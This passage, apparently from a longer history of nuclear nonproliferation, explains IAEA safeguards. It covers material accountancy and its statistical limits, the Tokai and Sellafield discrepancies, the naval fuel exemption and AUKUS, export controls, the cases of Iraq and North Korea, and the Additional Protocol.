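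The governments that negotiated the model also limited what inspectors could do. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. On routine inspections its staff may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance for each plant, and the state may object to an individual inspector. Uranium mines and ore-processing plants fall outside the inspection procedures. These limits addressed the fear of industrial spying that West German officials had voiced in 1967, and they kept costs down. They also meant that inspectors would spend nearly all their time at places the state had told them about.

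Almost every country eventually accepted these terms. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 of them had comprehensive agreements. The other eight were the five weapon states and three countries outside the treaty. In those three, India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors still work under INFCIRC/66-type agreements.

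### Quantities instead of intentions

INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Inspectors could not show that a government wanted a bomb. Because the definition includes "purposes unknown", they only have to show that a certain amount of plutonium or uranium is no longer in its recorded location.

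The model agreement also places much of the burden of proof on the state. The Board can report a state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot rule out a diversion, without having to prove that one took place. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

Measurement also eased a problem the American consultants had foreseen in 1946, that an inspector's questions would challenge a country's good faith. Inspectors weigh containers by the same method in dozens of countries, so doing it in one country doesn't imply suspicion. But a government can pass every inspection while planning to build a bomb later, because the plan doesn't change the material in its stores. The method also works only on material that inspectors know about, a weakness that Iraq exposed in 1991.

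### An inspection cycle

The state begins the cycle by sending the agency an initial report on all the nuclear material it must place under safeguards. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the state's agreement takes effect. The state also describes each plant's layout, how nuclear material moves through the building, and how the operator measures that material. Inspectors may visit to confirm that the plant matches the description.

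The agency uses these details to divide the plant into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves each area, and to establish what is inside when necessary. A reactor may form one area, but a reprocessing plant usually needs several, such as one for the spent fuel pool, one for the chemical process and one for the store of finished plutonium. If a process step involves trade secrets, the state can ask the agency to draw a special area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the equipment.

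The operator records every movement, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. The agency then matches each shipment with its receipt elsewhere. Typically once a year, the operator stops work and takes a physical inventory of everything in the area. The state must send the agency the results within 30 days of the inventory.

Inspectors come during the stocktaking or soon after it. They compare the reports with the plant's own records, count items and measure a random sample of them. Some instruments can identify uranium or plutonium inside a container by the radiation the material gives off. For greater accuracy, inspectors send small samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis. They also check the operator's scales and tank gauges, because most of the figures in the accounts come from that equipment.

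Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Once inspectors have measured the contents of a container, they can close it with a seal that shows any tampering, then check the seal on the next visit instead of measuring again. Cameras record movements around a storage pool or a reactor. The agency calls these methods containment and surveillance. Under INFCIRC/153, they are "important complementary measures" to accountancy. A camera can show that someone moved a flask, but not how much plutonium was in it.

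The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists several ways a state could cheat. It could falsify records, replace fuel assemblies with dummies, interfere with cameras or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are counting. Each check in the cycle guards against at least one of these. Sampling catches dummies, for example, and simultaneous visits to several plants would make borrowing harder.

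At the end of the cycle, INFCIRC/153 requires a statement for each material balance area giving the amount of material unaccounted for over the period and the limits of accuracy. If the discrepancy is too large to explain, the agency asks the state for clarification. It can also request a special inspection, with access to more places and information, but if the state does not agree to that access, the dispute goes to the Board.

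The model agreement caps the yearly inspection effort at each facility. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and annual throughput, in effective kilograms. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year could therefore receive up to about 2,680 inspector-days, or roughly seven inspectors every day. The maximum for a reactor is a sixth of an inspector-year.

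### How much, and how soon

The agency needed figures for "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so it is larger than the amount a finished weapon needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, while the significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms.

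Timeliness depends on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. In its glossary, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, gives the agency's corresponding detection goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (2005).

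| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

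These are planning goals, and the agency can relax the timing for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. The goals are not especially strict. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel*, from the American non-proliferation think tank NPEC, quotes the agency's definition of detection time as the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion and its discovery. If inspectors take the full month to discover that plutonium metal is missing, the state could have finished the metal parts about three weeks earlier. It would still have to assemble the weapon, a step that conversion time does not include.

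The figure for low-enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, is also generous. At 4 per cent enrichment, that amounts to 1,875 kilograms of uranium, which an enrichment plant could turn into about 69 kilograms at 90 per cent, or roughly two and a half significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. The agency accepts a larger unit and a longer delay because the state would first need an enrichment plant. Accepting them was safe in 1972, when few countries had one.

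### The arithmetic of missing material

Material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF, is the difference between what the books say an area holds and what the operator finds there:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 kilograms in spent fuel and sends out 7,900 kilograms as product and measured waste. According to its records, it should then hold 500 kilograms. The operator measures 470, so 30 kilograms are unaccounted for, nearly four significant quantities.

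The shortfall may have an innocent cause. In an area that holds only separate, countable items, such as fuel assemblies at a reactor, MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or missing material. But a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and passes the liquid through tanks and pipes. The operator estimates the plutonium from the volume and concentration of the liquid, and each measurement carries an error. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or leaves in waste that instruments measure poorly. The IAEA glossary lists the error expected when a well-run facility balances its accounts: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for a separate waste store.

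One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Because this is a standard deviation, a plant where no material had been diverted would still report a gain or loss larger than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three. Material unaccounted for (MUF) of 30 kilograms is well within the normal range.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. If they want no more than one false alarm in twenty honest years, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, which here is 132 kilograms. For a 95 per cent chance of setting off that alarm, a real loss has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss that accountancy can reliably detect is the sum of the two:

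E = 3.29 × relative error × throughput.

This E is a weight of lost material and is unrelated to the E in the formula for inspection effort. For the example plant, E is 263 kilograms, about 33 significant quantities. If someone removed exactly 8 kilograms over the year, the alarm would have about a 6 per cent chance of sounding, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken anything.

A more sensitive alarm would not solve the problem. Lyman argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the public would accept more false alarms in return for security, as it does at airports. But if inspectors raised an alarm at any shortfall, they would catch the 8-kilogram theft 54 per cent of the time and accuse an honest operator 50 per cent of the time. They could reliably detect a loss of 8 kilograms in annual accounts only if the plant cut its error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

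Uranium enrichment is easier to account for. A plant that takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, enough for about four large reactors, receives some 7,100 kilograms of uranium-235. With a measurement error of 0.2 per cent, inspectors can reliably detect a loss as small as about 47 kilograms, which is below the significant quantity of 75 kilograms. The greater danger is that the operator brings in undeclared uranium or rearranges the centrifuges to enrich further than declared. Balancing the declared account would not reveal either, so inspectors also have to watch the equipment.

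### Closing the gap

Operators can reduce the error by balancing the books more often. If the example plant did so every month, each balance would cover 667 kilograms, and the smallest detectable loss would fall to 22 kilograms. With weekly balances, it would fall to about 5 kilograms. Operators cannot empty a working plant every week, so they estimate what is inside each tank and pipe from instrument readings, a method called near real time accountancy. Those estimates add errors that this calculation leaves out.

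Frequent balances work best against a single large theft. Someone who took 150 grams a week would have about 8 kilograms after a year without causing a noticeable loss in any one week. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, but how much this helps depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty over 52 weeks would be about 11 kilograms. If one tank gauge always reads slightly high, the errors accumulate and the uncertainty returns towards 80 kilograms.

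Seals and cameras have to cover what measurement misses, and they are most useful where material stands still. A store of finished plutonium adds no new measurement error while it stays sealed. In the process area, thick shielding and few exits make it hard to carry plutonium out, and inspectors can put cameras and radiation detectors at those exits. But the shielding also makes the inspectors' work harder. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling, which protect workers from radiation, may also make material less accessible for verification.

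The IAEA wrote its safeguards rules before it had much experience with the plants where those rules are weakest. Around 1980 it reported long experience with power reactors, limited experience with reprocessing and none with enrichment plants, which had only begun to come under safeguards. This inexperience hardly mattered for most countries, because they had only reactors and research laboratories, where inspectors could count items.

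### Miller's criticism and the replies

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group opposed to civil use of plutonium, published his paper, and Lyman recounts its argument. Miller applied the formula above to Japan's planned Rokkasho plant and found that, with an error of 1 per cent and annual accounts, accountancy could reliably detect a loss only if it reached 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. He thought the goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards work, partly because a weak international standard gives national authorities less reason to guard against theft by insiders.

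The IAEA had already conceded the arithmetic by using a second, looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what current instruments could detect at a given plant. By 1991 it had dropped that standard from its criteria. Lyman acknowledges that some people saw this as a move towards stricter rules, but suspects that the change hid an embarrassing number. Others defended the system, including J. E. Lovett, whose article *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* appeared in the physics newsletter APS (1990) that July.

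Miller's figures show only what bookkeeping can detect by itself. To take 8 kilograms unnoticed, a state would also have to get the material past the seals, cameras and detectors. But INFCIRC/153 makes accountancy the measure of fundamental importance and calls for a conclusion stated as a MUF figure. At a large reprocessing plant, that figure is compatible with the loss of many bombs' worth of plutonium.

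The record of actual plants supports Miller on accuracy and shows a further problem, delay. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained shortfall had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed that powder had stuck inside the sealed boxes where the work took place. Its instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 per cent, which on 69 kilograms is about 10 kilograms, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. In November 1996, after spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced that the shortfall was below 10 kilograms.

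Japan admitted in 2003 that the plutonium measured at the nearby reprocessing plant since 1977 fell 206 kilograms short of the amount estimated to be in the incoming fuel. It later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to discarded fuel casings and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The explanation is still plausible, because the figure for the incoming fuel was an estimate of what reactors had produced, not a measurement.

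In a joint paper of 2001, officials from British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) and Euratom described near real time accountancy as fully operational at Thorp, a large plant at the Sellafield reprocessing site in north-west England. In February 2005 an audit found 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield. BNFL, which operated the site, said that this did not mean any had left the site, and that its accounting methods were "internationally approved and recognized as best practice".

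That May the public learned that a broken pipe at Thorp had been leaking for about nine months. The leaked liquid held an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, about 24 significant quantities. It had stayed inside the building, so nobody had diverted anything. In accountancy's favour, the plant's safeguards staff noticed the discrepancy before any safety alarm revealed the leak, but they took eight months, and the goal is one month. BNFL stated in its own review that the accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

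Lyman writes as a critic of plutonium reprocessing, but the amounts and dates in these cases come largely from the operators and governments involved. The cases show that even honestly run plants produce large discrepancies that take years to resolve. A government that wanted to hide a diversion could offer the same explanations. Lyman grants that a few kilograms may matter less to a state that can build a secret plant than to a terrorist group that needs only one bomb.

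### Military uses left outside

This measurement applies to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. According to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this one-sidedness in 1967. They worried that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The United States responded by offering to open its own civil plants to inspection. It signed an agreement in 1977, which took effect in 1980, and the other four weapon states made offers of their own.

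Under these voluntary agreements, a weapon state lists some or all of its civil plants and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The state keeps its weapons programme off the list and can withdraw material from safeguards on the terms in its agreement. The arrangement spreads some of the burden of inspection but does not check progress towards disarmament under Article VI. In 1990 the IAEA Bulletin suggested that full safeguards on all peaceful material in the weapon states might be the most challenging change the agency could face.

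The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear explosives but not from operating nuclear-powered warships. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore allows such a state to take material out of safeguards for a military activity that the treaty permits, most obviously for submarine reactors. The state must tell the agency what it is doing and make clear that the use does not break any separate promise, covered by IAEA safeguards, to use that material only for peaceful purposes. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended.

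The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that must identify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. It consents only to matters such as timing and reporting. It does not approve the military activity and has no right to classified knowledge of it.

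While the exemption for submarine fuel lasts, the agency would know the declared amount of material but lack its normal means of checking it. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and each reactor holds many significant quantities. The wording also does not specify when the military activity begins. It might begin when a submarine goes to sea, or much earlier, when a factory starts making the fuel. The earlier date would exempt more of the fuel supply from inspection.

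Australia is now negotiating such an arrangement. Under AUKUS, a pact it announced with Britain and the United States in 2021, it is to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The head of the IAEA warned that October that the deal could set a precedent for other countries seeking nuclear submarines, according to *IAEA chief* (2021), a report from the Pacific Islands News Association (PINA). Australia does not intend to enrich uranium for the programme, and its partners plan to supply the reactors as sealed units, so it would be difficult to remove fuel secretly. A country that made its own naval fuel could cite the same paragraph without offering that reassurance.

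Australia and the IAEA's staff had not agreed on terms by 10 September 2026, when a British diplomat, Sonia Farrey, answered Chinese criticism at the Board on behalf of the three AUKUS partners. Her main argument in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) was that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment, provided that they are not for weapons and comply with safeguards. She promised that the arrangement would let the agency continue to meet its technical objectives, and accused China of using the agenda for political ends.

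Farrey rejected suggestions that the partners would bypass the Board and said the finished arrangement would come to the Board "for appropriate action". She did not specify whether members would vote on it or only take note of it. Paragraph 14 requires the agreement of "the Agency" without mentioning the Board, so it does not answer the question either.

The submarines also face opposition in Australia. On 4 November 2026, an independent inquiry called on the government to abandon the purchase. Its five commissioners included a former minister and a former defence chief. According to *Inquiry urges Australian gov't to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the commissioners cited cost, lost sovereignty and a delivery schedule that is "most likely" unachievable.

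## 1974 to 1997: India, Iraq and the gaps in safeguards

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement. The United States had supplied the heavy water that slowed the reactor's neutrons. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. Its government maintained that it had kept the promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion" of the kind that engineers might use to dig canals or free trapped gas.

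Other governments had taken the idea of civil nuclear explosions seriously. The United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes to develop them, and Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises to share their benefits. But an explosive that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon, so the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives for any purpose. India had refused to join the treaty.

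CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so 250 days a year at full power would yield about 10 kilograms, more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which India could mine, and India had opened its own reprocessing plant in the mid-1960s. IAEA inspectors had no right to visit CIRUS, and its suppliers relied on a loosely worded promise from India that nobody checked. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the agency existed, and the agency's 1965 inspection rules covered only what a state chose to submit.

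### Supplier controls

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India. In 1975 Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan, all nuclear exporters, began meeting privately in London. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. A separate committee of NPT members had already drawn up a list of nuclear exports that required safeguards, but France had not joined the treaty and took no part. The London group, which included France, extended the list and published its guidelines in 1978.

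Officials call this a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. It covers fissile material, reactors, heavy water, and equipment made specially for enrichment or reprocessing. Before a member approves a sale, the buyer's government must accept IAEA inspection of the item, protect it against theft, and promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive. That last promise closed the loophole India had used. The buyer must also obtain the same assurances from anyone it passes the goods to. Under the guidelines, suppliers should still show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, even when a buyer accepts every condition.

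A trigger list cannot cover ordinary industrial goods, and Iraq bought many of those in the 1980s. In 1992 the suppliers therefore added a second list for dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, high-strength steel and a type of pressure sensor used both in enrichment plants and in other industries. Most entries set a performance threshold. For example, a frequency changer, which controls the speed of an electric motor, is covered if it can run at 600 hertz or more and meets certain standards of power and precision. Centrifuges need such speeds, unlike most factory motors. Governments later also applied performance thresholds to AI chips.

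An exporter of a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. Officials consider who the buyer is, whether the stated use is plausible and whether the quantity fits it. If they refuse, they inform the other members, who are supposed to consult them before approving a similar sale. The group has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Each government enforces the rules through its own laws, so a buyer can look for a country with lax enforcement. It can also hide behind a trading company or order parts just below the threshold. The controls can make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but a determined state can still get round them.

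Many developing countries see the suppliers as a cartel that breaks the NPT's promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology. The suppliers can defend their basic trigger list by citing Article III of the treaty, which forbids members to export nuclear material or specialised equipment without safeguards. But a supplier may also refuse to export enrichment and reprocessing technology to a country that has passed every inspection. The treaty does not require such refusals, and the countries that make them often have enrichment or reprocessing plants themselves.

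In 1992 the group also agreed to supply trigger-list items to non-weapon states only if they accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons. In September 2008, after pressure from the United States, the group exempted India. India pledged to separate its civil plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, continue its voluntary halt to testing and tighten its export laws.

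Supporters argued that the deal would bring more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than decades of isolation had. Critics replied that importing fuel for power stations would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. Both points are sound. But the exemption badly weakened the group's claim to apply neutral rules, because India, whose test had led to the group's creation, gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons. NPT members had given up the right to weapons in exchange for that access.

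### Does civil help spread weapons?

Political scientists have tried to establish whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argued that civil nuclear aid makes a bomb programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, so leaders are more tempted to start one, especially if a security threat arises after they receive the aid. He used data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, which he also used in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009). His statistical models compared countries year by year and controlled for factors such as industrial capacity and military disputes.

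Nearly 80 per cent of the countries that began nuclear weapons programmes had first received civil nuclear assistance. The four exceptions (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) started before such assistance was available. Fuhrmann found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

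The 80 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because most countries received some civil help and only about twenty began a weapons programme. Those starts are spread over several thousand country-years, so a country's chance of starting a programme in any one year was well under 1 per cent, and would remain small even if aid tripled it. With so few cases, the results can also change if researchers date the start of a handful of programmes differently.

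Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied assistance from the IAEA itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The agency's technical cooperation goes mainly to developing countries and usually meets different needs from commercial sales. They found that states receiving projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to waste, were more likely to pursue weapons. This supports the old worry about having one body both promote and police nuclear energy, but only for fuel-cycle projects. Much of the agency's other assistance concerns medicine and farming.

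Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's conclusions in *Correspondence*. Kroenig had argued in separate work that the dangerous transfers are the sensitive ones, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. If he is right, a study that counts every agreement mixes a few harmful transfers with many harmless ones.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor. Fuhrmann himself found that suppliers mostly helped countries for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally or a rival's enemy. The recipients often have dangerous neighbours, and so have their own reasons to want a bomb. Controlling for past military disputes removes some of this bias, but cannot account for what a government privately feared or intended.

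Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined national power programmes instead of aid agreements and concluded that analysts overstate the link between nuclear energy and weapons. He accepts that a power programme increases a country's technical ability to build weapons. But he argues that it also attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and exposes the country to sanctions that could cut off fuel and equipment for its power stations.

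The historical record fits Nicholas Miller's argument. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, only India and Pakistan were running a commercial power station before they had a working device. Fuhrmann and Miller can both be largely right, because they measured different things. A research reactor and a few hundred trained scientists give a government useful skills without making it depend on foreign fuel, as it would with a fleet of imported power reactors. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about enrichment, reprocessing and large research reactors than about ordinary power stations.

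### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year, counted the fuel for its research reactors and found nothing missing. Their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990, gave the same result. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and gave the IAEA far wider powers to search the country. Within months inspectors had uncovered a programme that employed thousands of people, used several enrichment methods and had a group working on bomb design.

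The most advanced enrichment effort used calutrons, machines from the American wartime project. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends the lighter atoms into a slightly tighter curve. The radius of the curve depends on the square root of the mass, so the paths of the two isotopes differ by

√(238 / 235) − 1 = 0.0064,

or about 0.6 per cent. If the beam curves with a radius of one metre, the isotopes land about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, and collectors can catch them separately. The method uses enormous amounts of electricity, and the United States had abandoned it for uranium enrichment after the war. Much of the design was public, so Iraq could build many of the parts without buying anything on a trigger list. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the huge magnets away from a military base while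 Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

In 1946 the American consultants had feared that inspectors would not recognise a plant built on a new principle, but the plant Iraq hid used an old one that few people still expected anyone to use.

Material accountancy had worked as designed. Nothing was missing from the accounts because the calutrons used uranium that Iraq had never declared. Some of it came from Iraq's own phosphate mines, which lay outside routine inspection. At Tuwaitha, the inspectors went only to agreed points in the declared buildings, while Iraq was doing secret work elsewhere on the site.

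The law was broader than this practice. The model agreement of 1972 gives the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and it permits special inspections at other places. But to request one, the agency needed a reason to suspect a particular place, and it had little information beyond what states reported. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on declared material and activities.

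Iraq also planned a traditional diversion. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb. The plan relied on finishing much of the work between two inspections. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but perhaps too late to prevent a bomb. The war stopped the project before Iraq could build one.

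The IAEA's Board responded in early 1992 by reaffirming the agency's right to carry out special inspections at undeclared locations. It also asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build one. Until then, many had reported new plants only six months before nuclear material was due to arrive.

### Looking for what a state has left out

The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes the IAEA as verifying both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. A declaration is correct if the declared material exists in the stated form and amount, and complete if the state has left out nothing it had to report. Iraq's declaration had looked correct but was badly incomplete. Inspectors can check correctness by counting and measuring declared material, but measurements at declared sites cannot prove completeness.

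North Korea provided the first test after Iraq. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the laboratory where the work had taken place. The chemistry allowed them to date the separation. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it starts to build up again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

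t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R).

A ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. The formula ignores the decay of the americium, which is too slow to make much difference over a few years. The samples contained plutonium of several ages, which suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium. North Korea had evidently separated more than it admitted, though inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the excess was grams or kilograms.

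The answer probably lay in two buildings that appeared to store nuclear waste. The United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea had tried to disguise them. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and agreed with the United States in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. Inspectors never got the access they needed to establish the programme's history. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

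South Africa's government, by contrast, wanted inspectors to believe it. It had built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. Its first declaration listed its stock of highly enriched uranium without mentioning that most of it came from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. The inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had not kept enough material for a seventh weapon, which meant reconstructing more than a decade of production.

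Inspectors worked through the enrichment plant's daily operating records, interviewed staff and compared the uranium that had entered the plant with what had left it. Small errors in measuring the tails can greatly affect this comparison because a plant produces far more tails than enriched uranium. A plant that makes 400 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment might leave 86,800 kilograms of tails. If inspectors misjudge the share of uranium-235 in those tails by one hundredth of a percentage point, their estimate of the product will be wrong by 8.7 kilograms of uranium-235, about a third of a significant quantity.

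The IAEA eventually judged South Africa's account consistent with the evidence. That judgment depended heavily on the South African government opening its archives and inviting inspectors to go wherever they wished. In North Korea the agency had better laboratory evidence of a false declaration, but it could not compel the government to open two buildings.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards planned to take two years. The agency could introduce some improvements under existing agreements, including environmental sampling at places its inspectors already visited, but others required new legal authority. A special committee negotiated that authority in 1996 and 1997 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The Board approved the resulting Model Additional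 Protocol, published as INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol takes on duties in addition to those in its existing safeguards agreement.

| | Comprehensive agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also mines, research without nuclear material, makers of key equipment, specialised exports and ten-year plans |
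| Where inspectors may go | Agreed points in declared plants, except for special inspections | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and other places under certain conditions |
| Usual notice | A day to a week, depending on the material | 24 hours, or two hours in buildings on a site they are already visiting |
| Environmental samples | At places inspectors may already enter | Also at other locations the agency specifies |

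The wider declarations would make it harder to repeat what Iraq did. They cover every part of the fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste (NTI, 2021). A state must describe each building on a nuclear site, including those it says contain no nuclear material. It must report companies that make centrifuge parts or other specialised equipment, even if they never handle uranium. It must also report exports of such equipment, and the agency can ask the importing country to confirm that the equipment arrived. A government hiding a programme must therefore keep many more statements consistent, any of which may conflict with a trade record or a satellite image.

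Inspectors check these statements through what the protocol calls complementary access. On a nuclear site they may visit any building to look for undeclared material or activity. Elsewhere they normally need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, and must first give the state a chance to explain it. The protocol forbids the agency to verify every statement "mechanistically or systematically". Governments wanted this limit to keep costs and intrusion down.

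This right is more limited than the access "anywhere at any time" that news reports sometimes describe. The state can keep inspectors from seeing trade secrets or information that would help others build a weapon, for example by covering equipment or restricting where they walk, provided that they can still answer their question. If the agency wants samples from a location that the state has not declared and the state cannot provide access, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at neighbouring places or by other means. A government can exploit that wording to stall, though the delay may arouse suspicion.

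### A grain of uranium

Environmental sampling detects the tiny particles released by handling uranium or plutonium. These particles settle on a plant's floors, door frames and ventilation ducts and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe a surface with a clean cotton cloth, seal the cloth in a bag and send it to a laboratory. Analysts find individual particles and measure their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass.

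A grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about four trillionths of a gram but contains roughly nine billion uranium atoms, enough to distinguish natural uranium from reactor fuel or weapons-grade material. Analysing grains individually matters because an average can hide a highly enriched grain. If one grain at 90 per cent enrichment is mixed with a thousand similar grains of natural uranium, the average enrichment of the mixture is only about 0.8 per cent.

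This method complements accountancy. A swipe can show that someone once enriched uranium in a building, even if the owner denies it and the equipment was removed years ago, but not how much they enriched. The particles may also have arrived on second-hand equipment or a visitor's clothes, so a positive result usually leads to a dispute with the state.

Sampling works best when the agency knows where to look. The protocol allows for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water or soil across a region to search for unreported plants, but the Board must first approve the procedure and has never done so. For now, the agency relies on satellite images, trade data, published research and information from other governments to find hidden sites.

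### Judging a whole state

A group of the agency's staff evaluates each state by reviewing all this information together. They start by mapping the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For example, a state might enrich uranium from an undeclared mine in a secret plant, or divert spent fuel from a declared reactor and reprocess it in a hidden plant.

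The group estimates whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. To make the estimates comparable, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Short routes that involve plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get the highest detection goals. The staff then choose inspections and other checks to meet those goals. A country with an enrichment plant will get more attention than one with a small research reactor, even if both have perfect records.

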